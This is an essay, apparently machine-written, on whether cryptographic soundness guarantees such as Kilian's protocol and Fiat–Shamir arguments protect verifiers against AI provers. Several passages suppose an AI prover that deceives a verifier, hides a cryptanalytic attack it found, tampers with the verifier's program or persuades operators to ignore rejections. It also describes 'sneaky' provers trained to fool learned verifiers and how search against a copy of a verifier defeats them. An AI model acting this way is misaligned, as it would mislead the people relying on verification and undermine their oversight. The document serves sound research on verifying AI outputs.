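# Whether worst-case cryptographic adversary models already cover AI provers

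## What computational soundness promises and how a protocol delivers it

A proof protocol lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true. The verifier is normally weaker than the prover and has no reason to trust it. The verifier may be a phone that checks the output of a data centre, or a blockchain (a ledger that many computers share) that checks a batch of payments somebody else has processed. Cryptographers have studied such protocols since the mid-1980s. The central guarantee, called soundness, is that a prover who claims something false will almost certainly fail to convince the verifier, whatever the prover does.

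Most deployed systems rely on computational soundness, in which "whatever the prover does" means every cheating strategy that a computer could carry out in a feasible amount of time. A trained AI model runs in a feasible amount of time, so the guarantee seems to cover AI provers already. Whether it does depends on the guarantee's exact wording and the assumptions behind it, and both are easiest to see in one particular protocol.

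### Two kinds of soundness

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), first presented in an earlier version in 1985, is the source of the definitions. It defines an interactive proof system as a pair of machines, a prover and a verifier, that exchange messages about a common input x. The input encodes a claim, for example that a number has a certain property or that a program returns 7. Both machines may flip coins. The verifier must finish in polynomial time, meaning in fewer than n^c steps, where n is the length of the input and c is a fixed number. Polynomial time is the field's usual stand-in for "feasible". At n = 128, n^3 is about two million, while 2^n, which grows faster than any polynomial, is about 3.4 × 10^38.

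The pair of machines must meet two conditions. Completeness means that if the claim is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier accepts with probability close to 1. Soundness means that if the claim is false, no prover can make the verifier accept except with a very small probability. Goldwasser and colleagues defined "very small" as below 1/n^k for every k, once n is large enough. Cryptographers now call a quantity that shrinks this fast negligible. For example, 2^-n is negligible, but 1/n^10 is not, even though it is already tiny at n = 1,000. This definition is useful because a cheat who repeats an attack a polynomial number of times still has only a negligible chance of success.

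One of their examples shows how strong soundness can be. A number y is a quadratic residue modulo a large integer m if some square leaves the remainder y on division by m. Nobody knows a fast general way to tell residues from non-residues when the factors of m are unknown. The prover claims that y is a non-residue. To test this, the verifier flips n coins, and for each coin sends either a random square modulo m or y times a random square. The prover must say which of the two it was. If y is a non-residue, the two kinds of number differ, and a powerful enough prover can tell them apart. If y is a residue, y times a random square is just another random square, so the numbers reveal nothing about the coin flips. The prover can then only guess, and its chance of being right every time is 2^-n.

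That argument does not depend on the prover's computing power, so a prover with unlimited time would still be guessing. This is called statistical soundness, and as Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out, it means the verifier needs to trust only that its own coins are random.

Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau (1988), in *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge*, worked with a weaker prover. They thought unlimited computing power an interesting assumption in theory, and designed protocols for provers with realistic resources. Soundness then becomes computational soundness. In its modern form the definition runs as follows. Let V be the verifier, and let λ be the security parameter, a number that the designers choose and that sets the length of keys and hashes. The protocol is computationally sound if, for every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm P* and every false x,

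Pr[V accepts x after interacting with P*] ≤ μ(λ),

where μ is a negligible function. "Probabilistic" means only that P* may flip coins, and the probability is over the coins of both parties. The sole restriction on P* is its running time. Who wrote it, what it is for and how it came to exist do not enter into the definition.

An argument system is a proof protocol whose soundness is only computational. In *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, Brassard and Crépeau (1990) proposed calling a protocol an argument rather than a proof if the verifier's faith in the claim "must ultimately rest on an assumption". Their example was one of their own earlier protocols, in which a prover who could factor integers quickly could "prove" falsehoods. Its soundness rests on the assumption that fast factoring is impossible, which no one has proved.

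The main reason relevant here for accepting computational soundness, the weaker guarantee, is that it can greatly reduce the work of verification. Every true claim in NP has a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time, but one would like verification to take far less work than reading the certificate. *From Extractable Collision Resistance to Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments of Knowledge* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2011) summarises the known results. Any non-trivial saving under statistical soundness would have consequences for complexity theory that most researchers consider very unlikely. The savings can be very large under computational soundness, so short proofs of long computations usually rely on a computational assumption.

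### Kilian's protocol

*A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments* (Kilian, 1992) gave the first protocol to achieve such savings for all of NP. The protocol combines two older ideas, a proof format that can be verified by spot checks and a way to commit to a long string with a short one.

Spot checks do not work on ordinary proofs, because a million-line proof may have only one bad line, and a reader who samples three lines will almost certainly miss it. A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, rewrites the proof as a longer, highly redundant table, so that an error anywhere in the reasoning shows up nearly everywhere in the table. The checker uses coin flips to choose a few entries, reads them, and applies a simple test. The test always passes if the claim is true and the table was built correctly. If the claim is false, the test fails with probability at least 1/2, whatever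 the table contains.

A PCP alone does not save the verifier any work, as Micali (2000) explains in *Computationally Sound Proofs*. If the prover sends the whole table, receiving it takes the verifier longer than reading the original proof. If the prover keeps the table and answers questions about it, a dishonest prover can succeed every time, because it can wait to see which entries the verifier asks for and then make up consistent answers. The PCP guarantee applies only to a table that is fixed before the questions are asked. The verifier therefore needs a way to commit the prover to one table without receiving it.

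The Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle described in his 1979 thesis, does this with a hash function. A hash function maps an input of any length to a short output, here 32 bytes. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same output, and a hash function is collision-resistant if no efficient algorithm can find one. The prover hashes every entry of the table, then hashes neighbouring results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. This hash, called the root, is the commitment. To open an entry later, the prover sends the entry along with the hash beside its path at each level of the tree. The verifier recomputes the hashes along the path from the entry upwards and checks that the last one matches the root it already holds.

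Kilian's protocol puts the pieces together in four messages, which Chiesa, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments*, set out in this order:

1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a collision-resistant family and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover writes out the PCP table for the claim, builds the Merkle tree over it and sends the root.
3. The verifier flips the coins that the PCP checker needs and sends them.
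4. The prover works out which entries those coins select, and sends these entries with their openings.

The verifier accepts if every opening leads to the root and the PCP test passes on the opened entries.

The order of the second and third messages is essential because a prover who knew the coins before sending the root could fill in the selected entries to pass the test, put anything in the rest of the table, and commit to that. After sending the root, a dishonest prover can adapt its answers only by opening some entry to a value different from the one it committed to.

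If a prover could change an answer after committing, there would be two openings for the same position, with different entries, that both lead to the same root. The two computations can be compared level by level, starting at the root, where their outputs are the same. If the pairs of hashes that produced that output differ, they are a collision. If the pairs are the same, the computations also agree on the next hash down the path, and the same comparison applies there. The computations cannot agree all the way down, because they end in different entries, so at some level two different inputs gave the same hash. Anyone who holds both openings can find that collision by making this comparison, so changing an answer after committing is at least as hard as finding a collision.

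Cheating is still possible. Each joining step compresses 64 bytes to 32, so 2^512 possible inputs share 2^256 possible outputs, and there are enormous numbers of collisions. A prover with unlimited time would find one and could use it to deceive the verifier. Chiesa and colleagues describe fooling the verifier as "intractable, not impossible".

As Rothblum and Vadhan explain in *Are PCPs Inherent in Efficient Arguments?*, a PCP is sound against provers with unlimited computing power whose answers cannot depend on earlier questions, whereas an argument system is sound against provers who can adapt their answers but have bounded computing power. The Merkle tree converts the first guarantee into the second. The mathematics about false claims and failing tests is unconditional, and the only unproved assumption in Kilian's protocol is about the hash function.

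### The protocol in numbers

Suppose a table has 2^30 entries, and the PCP test reads 3 of them and accepts a false claim with probability 1/2. In the third message, the verifier can run 128 tests with independent coins, which reduces the probability of accepting a false claim to 2^-128 as long as the prover answers from the table it committed to. This requires 3 × 128 = 384 openings. A tree over 2^30 entries has 30 levels below the root, so each opening contains 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. The openings total 384 × 960 = 368,640 bytes, about 369 kB.

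If each entry is one byte, the table takes up about a gigabyte, nearly 3,000 times the size of the openings. The verifier computes around 12,000 hashes, which takes an ordinary laptop a small fraction of a second. The advantage grows with the computation, because a table a thousand times longer, with 2^40 entries, adds only ten levels to the tree and brings the openings to about 492 kB.

A cleverer commitment could not shorten the paths by much if it used only a hash function. Christ, Korten and colleagues (2026) proved in *Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM* that the number of hashes the verifier computes per entry must grow with the logarithm of the table's length, even when the hash function is perfectly random. Merkle trees with more than two branches at each node match this limit up to a constant factor.

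The figure of 2^-128 needs some care, because it covers only a prover who cannot break the commitment. Ball and Guan (2026), in *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space*, give the total error of Kilian's protocol as at most

ε_PCP + q · ε,

where ε_PCP is the chance that a false claim passes the tests, q is the number of opened entries and ε is the chance that an efficient attacker can open an entry to a second value. In the example the bound is 2^-128 + 384ε. If an attacker had a chance of 2^-100 of breaking the commitment in the time available, the second term would be about 2^-91 and would swamp the first. Running more tests would not help at all. It would shrink a term that is already irrelevant and slightly enlarge the one that matters.

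This is a general difference between proofs and arguments. Repeating an interactive proof reduces its error exponentially, but Damgård and Pfitzmann (1997), in *Sequential Iteration of Interactive Arguments and an Efficient Zero-Knowledge Argument for NP*, found that the effect of repetition on error is less simple for arguments, in particular when all the repetitions depend on a single instance of a hard problem. Intuitively, if the problem is finding collisions in a hash function, a prover who has found a useful collision can use it again in the next round.

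The definition of computational soundness describes what happens as λ grows, so it gives no figure for a 32-byte hash. Rothblum and Vadhan write the definition in a form that does give figures, with an error of at most s against every cheating prover of size at most f. Engineers need this form, but someone still has to supply the values of s and f.

### From four messages to one

Kilian's verifier has to be present, since it must send its coins after it receives the root. Micali removed this requirement by having the prover hash the claim and the root together and use the output in place of the verifier's coins. Anyone can repeat that calculation later, so the prover can publish the root and the openings as a single string that any number of verifiers can check. Replacing a verifier's random messages with hashes of the conversation so far is called the Fiat–Shamir transform, after Amos Fiat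 and Adi Shamir, who had used it in 1986 to build digital signatures.

Intuitively, the transform is safe because the prover can choose the root but not the coins. Every new root gives new coins that look random, and if there are k tests, each attempt at a false claim succeeds with probability 2^-k. A cheating prover should therefore expect to try about 2^k roots. Micali proved a bound of this kind for a truly random hash function. Real hash functions are not truly random, and the transform can fail for some protocols.

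A cheating prover also has more time when the argument is non-interactive. Brassard and Crépeau noted that in an interactive argument the prover has to break the assumption while the protocol is running, so an attack that takes months of computing is harmless. A prover who works alone with a fixed, public hash function can search for as long as it likes and publish only when it succeeds.

Micali acknowledged that false proofs exist in his system but claimed that nobody will find them. A proof is therefore convincing only to someone who believes that its author had limited computing resources. Micali considered this a small concession, since no physical process will ever carry out 2^1000 steps of computation.

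Bitansky and colleagues coined the term SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) for a short, single-message argument that a computation was done correctly. The phrase "of knowledge" adds to soundness the requirement that an efficient procedure can extract an actual certificate for the claim from any prover who convinces the verifier. The intended use was delegated computation, where a client gives a large task to an untrusted worker and wants to check the result with little computation.

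Nobody runs Kilian's protocol as he wrote it, because the known PCPs take far too much computation. Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues (2024) explain in *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments* that practical systems replace the PCP with an interactive oracle proof, in which the prover commits to several tables in turn and receives fresh random coins after each. These systems keep the Merkle trees, the random queries and the openings. Christ and colleagues list Google's age verification and the cryptocurrency network Starknet among the users of such hash-based systems, and cite an estimate that the systems secure billions of dollars on blockchains.

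Before a prover can make any table, somebody has to translate the claim into a form the tests can handle, usually a circuit, which is a network of simple gates joined by wires that carry values. Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau already used one in 1988, for a small logical formula in three variables. In their example p is true and q is false, so the gate for "p and q" outputs 0, and the next gate must take that 0 as an input. Checking the whole formula means checking each gate and wire separately and confirming that the final output is 1.

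Modern systems express these checks as equations called constraints. If a, b and c stand for the wires of an "and" gate, one constraint is c = a × b, and another, a × (1 − a) = 0, forces a to be either 0 or 1. The prover's table encodes the values on all the wires, and the random tests check that these values satisfy the constraints.

Writing a circuit by hand for every task is laborious, and a zkVM, or zero-knowledge virtual machine, makes it unnecessary. ("Zero-knowledge" refers to keeping the prover's inputs secret, a property separate from soundness.) Its designers write one set of constraints for a simple processor, describing how each instruction may change the memory and registers. A programmer then compiles an ordinary program for that processor, and the prover runs it, records every step and produces a SNARK showing that the record obeys the constraints. The idea is already in Micali's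 paper, where the basic claim is that a machine M, given the input x, outputs y after t steps, and the prover starts from the complete history of the run. In either case, the verifier learns that some record satisfies the constraints. Whether that record represents a correct run of the program depends on whether the designers wrote the right constraints.

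## The argument that an AI prover is already covered, premise by premise

The case for thinking that existing cryptography already handles AI provers is a short deduction. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. The soundness theorem covers every efficient prover.
2. An AI, together with its tools, is an efficient algorithm.
3. The AI can reach the verifier only through the messages of the protocol.
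4. The hardness assumption behind the theorem is true.
5. The deployed system is the protocol that the theorem analyses, at the size that the analysis requires.

The AI therefore cannot convince the verifier of a false statement, except with negligible probability. The deduction is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. The argument is useful because none of its premises concerns what the AI wants, how its developers trained it or how clever it is, all of which are hard to establish.

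Two of the premises, that the hardness assumption is true and that the deployed system matches the analysis, have to be judged on evidence. Nobody has proved that collision-resistant hash functions exist, and engineers choose parameter sizes partly by conjecture and make mistakes in verifier code. The other three premises depend mostly on what the definitions include and what the proofs establish.

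The premise that the theorem covers every efficient prover depends on a proof that the protocol is computationally sound. The premise looks the safest because the definition of computational soundness includes every efficient prover, but a protocol can fail to meet that definition. Testing cannot show that a protocol meets it, because there are infinitely many possible provers. Cryptographers cover them all at once with a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful cheating prover into an algorithm that breaks the hardness assumption.

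### Turning a cheating prover into a collision

Kilian gave only an informal analysis of his protocol in 1992. Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol*, wrote the reduction out as an explicit algorithm and worked out what it costs. Suppose that some prover P* convinces Kilian's verifier of a false claim more often than the spot checks should allow. The reduction takes the verifier's place and proceeds as follows:

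1. Run P* until it sends the root, and save its complete internal state.
2. Flip the verifier's coins, send them to P* and receive the opened entries.
3. If the openings are valid, copy the entries into a blank table.
4. Restore P* to the saved state and go back to step 2 with fresh coins.

Restoring the saved state is called rewinding. A single run of the protocol reveals only a few hundred entries, but after enough runs the reduction has recovered nearly the whole table that P* committed to.

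This table is now fixed and the claim is false, so the PCP guarantees that the table passes the verifier's tests with probability at most ε_PCP. P* passes more often than that from the same saved state. So for some coins, P*'s answers pass while the table's entries fail, which means at least one answer differs from the table. Either the reduction never filled in that entry, or it filled in another value. In the second case, it now holds two valid openings of the same position under the same root, which yield a collision in the hash function.

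Blank entries become rare as the number of runs, N, grows. If the coins select a given entry with probability δ, the chance that N runs all miss it and the next run selects it is δ(1 − δ)^N, which is at most 1/N for every δ. Over a table of ℓ entries, these chances add up to at most ℓ/N. Suppose P* succeeds with probability ε_PCP + 0.1, and the table has 2^30 entries. With about 21 billion runs, blank entries account for at most 0.05 of the 0.1 excess, so the reduction finds a collision with probability at least 0.05.

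In general, Chiesa and colleagues set N = ℓ/ε for a tolerance ε of one's choice and obtain a soundness error of at most

ε_PCP + ε_VC + ε,

where ε_VC is the chance that an attacker who runs about ℓ/ε times as long as P* can open some entry in two ways. They call this extra running time the price of rewinding, and it can be high. Take a table of 2^30 entries, a 32-byte hash and a prover that can afford 2^80 steps, and suppose that an attacker with t steps finds a collision with probability about t²/2^256, as for an ideal hash function. Leaving out constant factors, the best choice of ε gives a bound of ε_PCP + 2^-12, and 2^-12 is about one in 4,000. If one instead treats the hash function as truly random, the analysis can read the table directly from the prover's hash computations, without any rewinding, and 2^-12 becomes 2^-96.

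The large gap between the two figures comes from the method of proof, and 2^-12 does not correspond to any attack. But the gap does mean that, at realistic sizes, "the theorem covers every efficient prover" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. The theorem that assumes only collision resistance gives a poor bound, and getting a good one requires assuming much more about the hash function. A second analysis in the same paper replaces the factor ℓ/ε with one that grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, if the commitment also resists attackers whose running time is limited on average but can occasionally be much longer.

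Nothing in the reduction depends on how P* works. The reduction sends coins, receives entries and compares them, and Rothblum and Vadhan noted that all the constructions they knew of have this property. P* could be a hand-written program, a blind random search or a neural network that nobody understands, and a false proof could result from a plan to deceive or an error in training. Intelligence matters only to the extent that it raises the prover's chance of success or lowers its running time, and the formula already includes both. If an AI could fool Kilian's verifier, running it in a simple loop would find hash collisions, though rewinding would take extra computation.

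### Whether an attack exists and whether anyone finds it

"No efficient algorithm finds collisions" can mean either that no such algorithm exists or that nobody knows one. The difference is easy to overlook when the adversary is an ordinary program, but it matters more when the adversary can do research, because research is how people discover algorithms.

Suppose first that no efficient algorithm exists. An AI's reasoning is itself a computation, and so is any search it makes for a better attack. If a feasible amount of reasoning led to an attack, and a feasible amount of further computing led from the attack to a collision, then the whole process would be an efficient algorithm for finding collisions, which contradicts the assumption. Greater intelligence therefore gains the AI nothing. (Nor do the weights of a trained model provide a way around this, since Rothblum and Vadhan's definition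 already allows the prover any precomputed advice that fits within its size limit.)

Now suppose that an efficient algorithm for finding collisions exists but nobody has found it yet. The reduction still correctly shows that a cheating prover yields a collision finder, but this no longer contradicts anything. Whoever finds the algorithm first can prove false statements while everyone else still trusts the verifier, and a more intelligent prover is more likely to find it first.

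For the hash functions in everyday use, the claim that no efficient collision-finding program exists is false. Rogaway (2007) pointed out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that since collisions always exist, so does a very short program that has one stored and prints it. But no one knows what to store. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *A footnote on collision-resistance* that calling the hash function SHA-512 collision-resistant really means that "no human being knows the algorithm" for finding collisions.

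Theorists usually avoid the problem by having the verifier draw the hash function at random from a large family, as in the first message of Kilian's protocol. A program with one stored collision is useless against a function that the verifier draws afterwards. But each hash function used in practice is a single fixed function. Rogaway considered treating SHA-1, an older standard, as a random draw from some family, but found the idea unconvincing because the US standards agency NIST had never indicated that it chose SHA-1 at random.

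Rogaway's solution was to change the form of the theorem. The traditional form is that if an effective attack on the protocol exists, then an effective collision finder exists. For a fixed hash function this is trivially true, because the collision finder exists anyway. A better form is that anyone who knows an attack on the protocol also knows a collision finder, since the proof contains explicit instructions for converting one into the other. An even better form covers people who merely possess an effective means of attacking the protocol and may not know how it works. Rogaway's examples were a tamper-resistant device, a big executable program and a brain that does some task well.

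That last version, which the rewinding reduction satisfies, suits AI provers well, since the developers of a large model possess its abilities without understanding them. But it also shows a limit of Rogaway's view that a hash function is collision-resistant because people can't find a collision. If AI systems also look for collisions, that inability is no longer enough, because a model could have a method that no person has. The absence of published collisions is good evidence about what researchers can do, but weaker evidence about a new AI system's abilities.

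The gap between existence and discovery is not limited to hash functions. Cryptographers commonly conjecture that AES-128, a standard cipher, has 128 bits of security, and the research literature defined this to mean that no attack exists that is both much faster than 2^128 steps and likely to succeed. In *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete: the power of free precomputation*, Bernstein and Lange (2013) gave strong evidence that such attacks do exist, both for AES-128 and for standard versions of several public-key systems. They exist under this definition because it counts the time an attack takes to run but not the work of finding it. The conjecture was reasonable for attacks that people could find, but the definition made it a false claim about all attacks that exist.

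In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack that its Claude Mythos model had found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Green's *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* explains that the attack roughly halves the scheme's bits of security and contains no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it. HAWK is not a proof protocol, and the attack still takes exponential time, so longer keys could in theory repair the scheme. But HAWK had been open to this attack since its designers settled on it, and people had missed it until an AI found it. A dishonest prover that found such an attack would have no reason to disclose it, as Anthropic did.

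### Whether an AI with its tools is one efficient algorithm

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed protocols in which a single untrusted AI has to convince a much weaker verifier. They consider it obvious that AI models, "while powerful, are still computationally bounded". This is hard to dispute for one model on one computer. Real AI systems have features that make them seem less like textbook algorithms, but most of these features don't undermine the claim.

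A language model chooses each word by random sampling. The definition of soundness already allows the prover to make random choices, and the reduction can handle them. In Rogaway's version of the rules, a reduction may reset an attacker any number of times but may not see or control the attacker's random choices, which are fresh on each run.

A prover with memory across sessions is an algorithm with a lasting internal state, which the reduction can save and restore. Memory does affect how running time is counted, because if an AI makes a million attempts and keeps notes, the relevant figure is the total over all the attempts.

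Tools are programs, and the computation they use counts as the prover's. Rogaway explicitly adopted the rule that when an algorithm calls an outside procedure, the procedure's computing time counts towards the algorithm's own, even if the answer seems to arrive in a single step. A small model that can send jobs to a data centre therefore counts as an adversary with the data centre's computing power.

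The same rule covers many cooperating agents. A thousand agents amount to one algorithm that does a thousand times the work, however they divide it. For an ideal 32-byte hash, a roughly thousandfold increase in work, from 2^80 steps to 2^90, raises the chance of a collision about a millionfold, from about 2^-96 to 2^-76, which is still far too small to matter.

The definition may not cover a prover that gets human help, because it covers algorithms and nobody has proved that a person is one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) has a similar limitation, since its result about interactive proofs treats the verifier as an algorithm and would need a separate formalisation for an actual human. When a human helps the prover, the reduction would have to return that person to an earlier state of mind, which nobody can do. A brain is a physical system, so it is plausible that some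 feasible computation could match whatever it contributes to an attack, but this is an extra assumption that no theorem in cryptography supplies. The assumption matters little in practice, because people are far too slow to carry out any large part of a 2^80-step computation and can contribute only ideas. An idea supplied beforehand is one more piece of precomputed advice.

An AI model on conventional hardware can also be rewound, even if it keeps track of its situation. Its state consists of the weights, the text so far, its notes and files, and the state of any tools, all of which a computer can copy. The restored copy contains no trace of the earlier runs, so it cannot detect them and behave differently. If the AI consults a website between receiving the coins and answering, the website is part of the prover too, and the copy has to include it. Nobody could copy the live internet in practice,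 but the reduction is a step in a proof, which requires only that the prover as a whole is an algorithm whose state one could copy in principle.

### Provers with quantum computers

A quantum computer violates this requirement. By the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state, so the reduction cannot save a copy of the prover's state. Reading out the prover's answer is a measurement, which can alter the state irreversibly, so a single run may leave the prover unusable for the next. As Chiesa and colleagues stressed in their 2021 paper on post-quantum arguments, the hash function may be secure against quantum attack while the proof that derives the protocol's security from it fails. Kilian's protocol went almost three decades without a proof that covered quantum provers.

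Continuing to question the prover from its damaged state can fail. The 2021 paper describes a case, adapted from earlier work by Mark Zhandry, in which a prover answers the first challenge correctly with some small probability, but the expected number of correct answers never gets much above one half, however many more challenges it receives. The best earlier tool, a lemma by Dominique Unruh, guarantees k correct answers with probability about ε^(2k−1), where ε is the prover's initial chance of success. That is useful when k is 2 or 3. For a table of 2^30 entries, of which each run opens 384, the reduction needs at least 2.8 million correct answers, and even with ε = 1/2 the guaranteed probability is around one in 2^5,600,000.

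The new proof works because the reduction only needs a state that is equally good at answering challenges, not the original state. After each answer, the reduction alternates between two measurements. One tests whether the prover would still answer a random challenge with probability at least ε, and the other repeats the measurement that disturbed the state. The reduction continues until the test succeeds, which takes a constant number of measurements on average. This restores the prover's chance of success, though the repaired state may be very different from the original. No one knows how to carry out the test both exactly and efficiently, and the hardest part of the paper shows that an approximate version is good enough.

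The proof also requires the hash function to be collapsing, not just collision-resistant. Recording an answer must not disturb the prover in any way that an efficient algorithm could detect, and collision resistance is not known to guarantee this. Roughly, a hash function is collapsing if, when a quantum computer holds a blend of many inputs with the same hash, no efficient algorithm can tell whether somebody has measured which input it is. Such functions exist if learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors, is hard for quantum computers.

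In *Post-Quantum Zero Knowledge, Revisited* (2021), Lombardi, Ma and Spooner developed another rewinding method, which also covers Kilian's protocol with a collapsing hash function. In 2024, Chiesa and colleagues extended quantum rewinding to protocols with many rounds, which are closer to what engineers build, although their proof covers only the interactive form. They also pointed out that many other succinct arguments have security proofs only against conventional attackers, even though the assumptions they use seem safe from quantum computers. So for an AI with access to a quantum computer, the claim that a security proof covers "every efficient prover" needs to be checked for each protocol.

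### Outside the protocol's messages

In the mathematical model, the verifier is an abstract machine that reads messages, flips coins that nobody can predict, and accepts or rejects. The prover can influence it only by choosing what to send. A real verifier is a program on a computer, with an operating system, a network connection and people who maintain it. If an AI altered that program, learned the coins in advance, changed the result on its way to the user or persuaded the operator to ignore a rejection, the soundness theorem would still be true but would no longer protect the user.

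Improving the cryptography doesn't help here. A longer hash makes collisions harder to find, but it doesn't make the verifier's computer any more secure. Ordinary computer security has to ensure that the protocol's messages are the only way the AI can affect the verifier, and it isn't guaranteed to work against every efficient attacker. So the AI's skill, which didn't matter in the reduction, matters again.

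### The statement proved and the statement that matters

Even a perfectly isolated verifier learns only that a particular formal statement is true. For AI systems, the statement researchers have worked on most is that a certain model produced a certain output from a certain input. *Beyond Training* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof of inference as a proof that the provider attaches to each output to show, without revealing the model's weights, that a specific model computed that output from specific inputs.

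This protects against cheating by the company that runs the model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), for instance, the adversary is an untrusted server that may return something other than the model's answer. A customer who pays for a large model has good reason to want protection from a provider who secretly substitutes a smaller one. But the proof doesn't protect against the model itself. When model M gives the wrong answer y, "M produced y" is a true statement, and an honest server can prove it. Soundness concerns only false statements, so it doesn't apply here, whether M made a mistake or set out to mislead.

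The protection is also slow and costly at present. Measurements in *zkComposer* (2026) show that an existing system, zkGPT, takes 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens (word fragments) of output on a machine with 192 processor cores. That is about 1,560 times as long as the 94.55 milliseconds the same machine takes to generate the response. *Beyond Training* found no such product at any of the four vendors it examined, and estimates that the cost for the largest models is orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable.

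Proving something closer to correctness, such as a model's high score on a set of test questions, narrows the gap but doesn't close it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a sound proof can certify over 99% accuracy on the audit data for a model that gets less than 30% right on fresh data of the same kind. The proven claim was true of the audit data, but the auditor wanted to know how the model would behave in use.

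Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that AI agents prove that their actions comply with a policy. Someone writes the policy as a logical formula, a compiler translates the formula into constraints on polynomials, and the agent attaches to each action a short proof that the constraints hold. The receiving system rejects any action without a valid proof. For example, a policy might allow an invoice to be paid only if the amount is below $10,000 and the supplier is on an approved list. The certificate proves that both conditions hold, even if the agent is hostile, but it does not show whether the supplier delivered anything. Gabbay acknowledges that the certificate also does not show that the policy was wise or that the compiler was free of bugs, and holds that cryptography alone cannot close the gap between the specification and what people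 actually need.

The gap is easy to miss when there are two separate claims of soundness. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) combines a cryptographic proof with model checking, a family of methods for establishing that a system always satisfies a formal property. The certification method is sound if every system that passes has the property, and the proof system is sound if a cheating prover cannot fake a pass. The paper warns against conflating the two, because an unsound certification method can pass a system that lacks the property, and a flawless proof system would then correctly prove that the system had passed.

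Much of what people ask of AI systems has no formal statement. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, where a passage is correct if a competent person would judge it so. Classical proof protocols require a computation with a precise mathematical description, which human judgement lacks. Chen and colleagues therefore treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that the computation can query but not inspect. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no protocol can handle every computation of this kind efficiently. If the outcome depends on all of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check each one.

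Their own protocols work when the outcome is robust, meaning that it stays the same if a small fraction of the answers change, so the verifier can spot-check. In their most efficient protocol for robust computations, which is computationally sound, the number of questions to the human grows in inverse proportion to that fraction. If the verdict on a contract would survive changes to 1% of the judgements, the verifier needs on the order of a hundred judgements, however long the contract is. They also give statistically sound protocols for robust computations. These need no hardness assumption, but they take more rounds and more work for the verifier. In each case, the AI proves only that the checking procedure approves the contract given these people's answers. If the same clause would mislead all of them, the procedure approves the contract and the proof is still valid.

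## Soundness against every prover and soundness against trained provers

Many researchers who want AI systems to justify informal answers train the verifier as well as the prover. They take the words "completeness" and "soundness" from the theory of interactive proofs, but in much of this work soundness covers far fewer provers than it does in cryptography.

### Verifiers that learn from examples

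In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted large language models to write solutions to grade-school maths problems that a much smaller model, and eventually a person, could check. They call a verifier sound if it rejects every incorrect solution from any prover in the same model family as the one whose answers people want to use. They restricted the definition to one family because they were asking whether one system can trust another of a certain size, design and training. In practice they settled for a verifier that rarely accepts wrong solutions that a limited amount of training can produce.

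In each round of training, a new verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then trains by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. In its helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing, and in its sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convincing. Both kinds of solution go into the next verifier's training data.

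To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers only to deceive them, using three different reward schemes. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's training compute. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. They describe their attacks as "far from complete" and know of no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in the family.

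They also proved that perfect completeness and soundness correspond to an equilibrium of the game in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then responds as well as it can. But in the proof, the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Language models can compute only some of these functions, and training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

Hammond and Adam-Day came closer to the cryptographic definition in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). Their prover and verifier exchange several messages, and the game scores them on their worst input rather than on their average across inputs. They proved that the verifier-first equilibria of this game are exactly the valid interactive proofs, which are sound against any prover. Finding such an equilibrium is difficult because a finite set of examples may not include the worst input.

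In their larger experiment, a verifier (GPT-4o-mini) used the help of a stronger prover (GPT-4o) to decide whether a Python program met a plain-English description. For each task, the data contained a working program and one with a subtle bug, typically an edit of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the best protocols improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. To estimate worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day ran the trained models ten times on each test program and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. This measure is more demanding than average accuracy, but it still tests the verifier only against the prover from training. They acknowledge that such methods would keep the strength of the underlying theory in cryptography but do not in machine learning.

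### Why a new prover can defeat a trained verifier

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^940 possible 200-token solutions. The verifier is trained on a tiny sample of these, and its scores for the rest depend on how well it generalises. The sample comes from particular provers, so a stronger prover, or one trained with a different reward, may write wrong solutions unlike any in the sample. Kirchner and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they trained verifiers against provers rewarded only for being convincing, the verifiers became more resistant to their other two attacks in some cases but not in others.

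A low average error gives little protection against a prover that searches for mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts one in a million of a prover's wrong solutions. A prover with a copy of the verifier can generate a few million wrong solutions and submit one that passes, and reinforcement learning can make the search much faster. If the verifier always gives the same text the same score, that solution will pass every time. In Kilian's protocol, practising on a copy of the verifier does not help, because the real verifier flips fresh coins after the prover has committed to its table.

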